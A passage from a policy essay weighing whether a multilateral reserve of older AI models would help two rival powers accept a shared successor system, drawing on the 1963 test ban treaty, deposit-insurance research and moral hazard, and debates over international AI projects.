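The ratings are judgements, and a different settlement could change them. A manual fallback is worth having alongside any of the other three. National backups would be sensible for two powers that trusted each other fairly well. A multilateral reserve suits a narrower case, in which each power insists on having a capable backup but will not accept the other keeping one on its own soil.

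### Does a fallback make it easier to give something up?

Supporters of a reserve can argue that it would reassure A and B enough to retire their own systems. American military leaders faced a smaller version of this decision in 1963, over a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had reason to be careful, because the United States had recently struggled to resume testing after a pause. It had stopped in 1958 and dismantled most of its test facilities, so restarting was slow and painful when the Soviet Union suddenly carried out 45 tests in 65 days from September 1961.

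The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963) supported the treaty on condition that the government keep testing underground, maintain modern weapons laboratories, improve its ability to detect Soviet violations, and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The Senate approved the treaty the following month.

This is fair evidence that a fallback can win over the people most likely to oppose a restriction. But the Joint Chiefs also expected political gains, including a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China, and thought these outweighed the technical disadvantages. The United States also controlled all four safeguards without relying on a foreign custodian, so the case supports sealed national backups more directly than a multilateral reserve. By October 1969 the responsible agencies had let the readiness decline,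 cutting the programme's funding and accepting a longer delay before atmospheric tests could resume.

The reserve can also be compared to a guarantee on bank deposits. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound one can collapse if everybody withdraws at once, and anyone who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. In the economists Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, a guarantee that everyone believes stops the panic and costs nothing, because nobody needs to claim on it. A power that hides an old AI model because it expects its rival to do the same is acting much like a nervous depositor, and a reserve might reassure it in the same way.

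But Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024), in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, stress that the guarantee has to be credible. If depositors see even a small chance that the insurer will run out of money, it again makes sense for them to rush to withdraw their deposits. The paper cites a study of Denmark, where capping the guarantee halved the deposits above the new limit. A and B would likewise need to see the reserve work in regular tests before they relied on it.

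The comparison with deposit insurance is also limited, because an insured depositor gains nothing by joining a bank run, whereas a secret model could still give A a lead over B. A reserve can remove fear as a motive for cheating, but not the desire for such a lead.

### Does it make people careless?

The opposing argument is that a reserve would encourage A and B to adopt the successor before they had examined it properly. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else covers the losses. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to software in which AI agents act for people. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers may be tempted to relax the check that an agent is doing what its user intended. The developer gains speed, while others are left with the constant repairs. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford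 and colleagues in which spending on safety can similarly increase danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Both arguments are theoretical, and the best data come from banks. *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) covers 4,109 banks in 96 countries. In 2004–2006, banks in countries with generous deposit insurance took more risk. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, those banks were safer than others, but not by enough to make up for the earlier harm. Crisis years made up half of the study period, far more than usual, so the long-run balance is probably worse. Good supervision reduced the harm in normal years.

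Other studies reached different conclusions. Kgari, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined 54 African countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that more deposit insurance was associated with more stable banks and less lending to private borrowers. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports on a paper covering 1994 to 2015, which found that banks that relied more on insured deposits generally took as much risk as other banks, or less. One explanation is that a bank with stable funding is under less pressure to chase profits. A power with a dependable backup might similarly feel less pressure to ignore a warning about the successor.

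A and B have more reason to be careful than an insured bank. A bank's owners keep the profits from a risky loan and leave the insurer with much of the loss, whereas A's and B's own citizens would suffer if the successor failed, even with a reserve. But the officials who approve the successor may be thinking about a deadline. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that people sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, depending on whether they can see the measure, think it works and have a motive to change their behaviour, and on how much control they have. Officials in a hurry to launch the successor would meet all four conditions. Research on this effect is almost entirely about injuries and health, though, so applying it to treaty negotiators is a guess.

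Even slight carelessness could outweigh the reserve's benefit, because it would also make failures more likely that no reserve can answer. Suppose such a failure would do harm of 1,000, and that the reserve leads to slightly worse vetting, which raises the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds

0.001 × 1,000 = 1

to the cost, and turns the earlier surplus of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. If the harm is human extinction, 1,000 is far too low.

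In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm overall if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. To limit that carelessness, an insurer can monitor customers, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, would like a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, to cover a few large AI developers against catastrophe.

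A reserve already leaves its users with part of the loss, because its older models and narrow tools do less than the successor. The custodian can also monitor users, but it has less reason than an insurer to be strict because it loses no money when the successor fails. A threat to refuse help is much less credible. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the American authorities protected all its depositors, including those whose deposits exceeded the insured limit. No custodian would leave hospitals without working systems to punish officials who had skipped a test three years earlier. Any penalty for poor vetting therefore has to come before the successor goes into service. The negotiators could write the tests for the successor as if no reserve existed, and give the final decision on the successor to people who have no part in running the reserve.

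### Keeping the hope of defection alive

Critics can also object that as long as A's last model exists in storage, some officials in A will hope to leave the settlement and will plan for the model's return. The test ban gives this objection some support. The laboratories and underground tests that reassured the Joint Chiefs also kept the arms competition going, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs' most serious reservation, however, was about the opposite danger, that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant.

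Supporters of a reserve can reply that without one, the same officials would hide a copy. This is persuasive if the reserve replaces secret copies, but a power could easily keep secret copies as well. Officials should also lose hope of defecting as the stored models fall behind, unless the settlement freezes progress everywhere.

For a cap on training compute, Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice in roughly 70% of the international agreements in the study Finke cites. If A could leave the settlement on those terms and collect its last model, the reserve would do little more than delay A's access to it. The treaty should therefore say that withdrawal gives nobody a right to a deposit. If the settlement itself ends, the custodian should return both powers' models on the same day.

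### Who favours shared capacity, and who distrusts it

Support for international control of AI comes partly from concern about the race to develop it. Finke writes that several companies say they want to slow down but fear that others would overtake them. A single global project could spend more time on safety, and governments could restrict it as needed. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the 1946 idea of international control, but accept that states would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

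Finke also gives the main reason for distrust. A successful global project could become powerful compared with any one of its members, and few governments would want to create such a body. If the agreement also kept restrictions in force until a particular state took part, that state could prolong them by staying out.

Others favour pooling capacity among allies only. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares private, national and American-led allied projects on seven points. It ranks the allied project first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. It rejects a joint project between the United States and China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. It also acknowledges that an allied project could reduce the number of frontier developers from perhaps four to one, and would need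 strong oversight by legislatures and courts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless project under the American government's direct control could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

These objections apply much more strongly to the shared successor than to a reserve. A reserve develops nothing new, and if its custodian has no role in running the successor, the reserve slightly reduces the power of whoever runs it. Someone who distrusts concentrated power might therefore oppose the settlement but still want a reserve if the settlement went ahead. The usual arguments for joint projects also apply poorly to a reserve. Allies might share the cost of a frontier training run because one country can't afford it alone, but A and B could each afford their own backup and would share one only because neither trusts the other with it.

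The history of nuclear control suggests that the reserve should also not preserve one power's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's account, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. B could make the same complaint about a reserve that held each power's last separate models, because if the settlement collapsed and both took their models back, A would regain the lead it had when it signed. An older model that both powers already know would give neither a lead.
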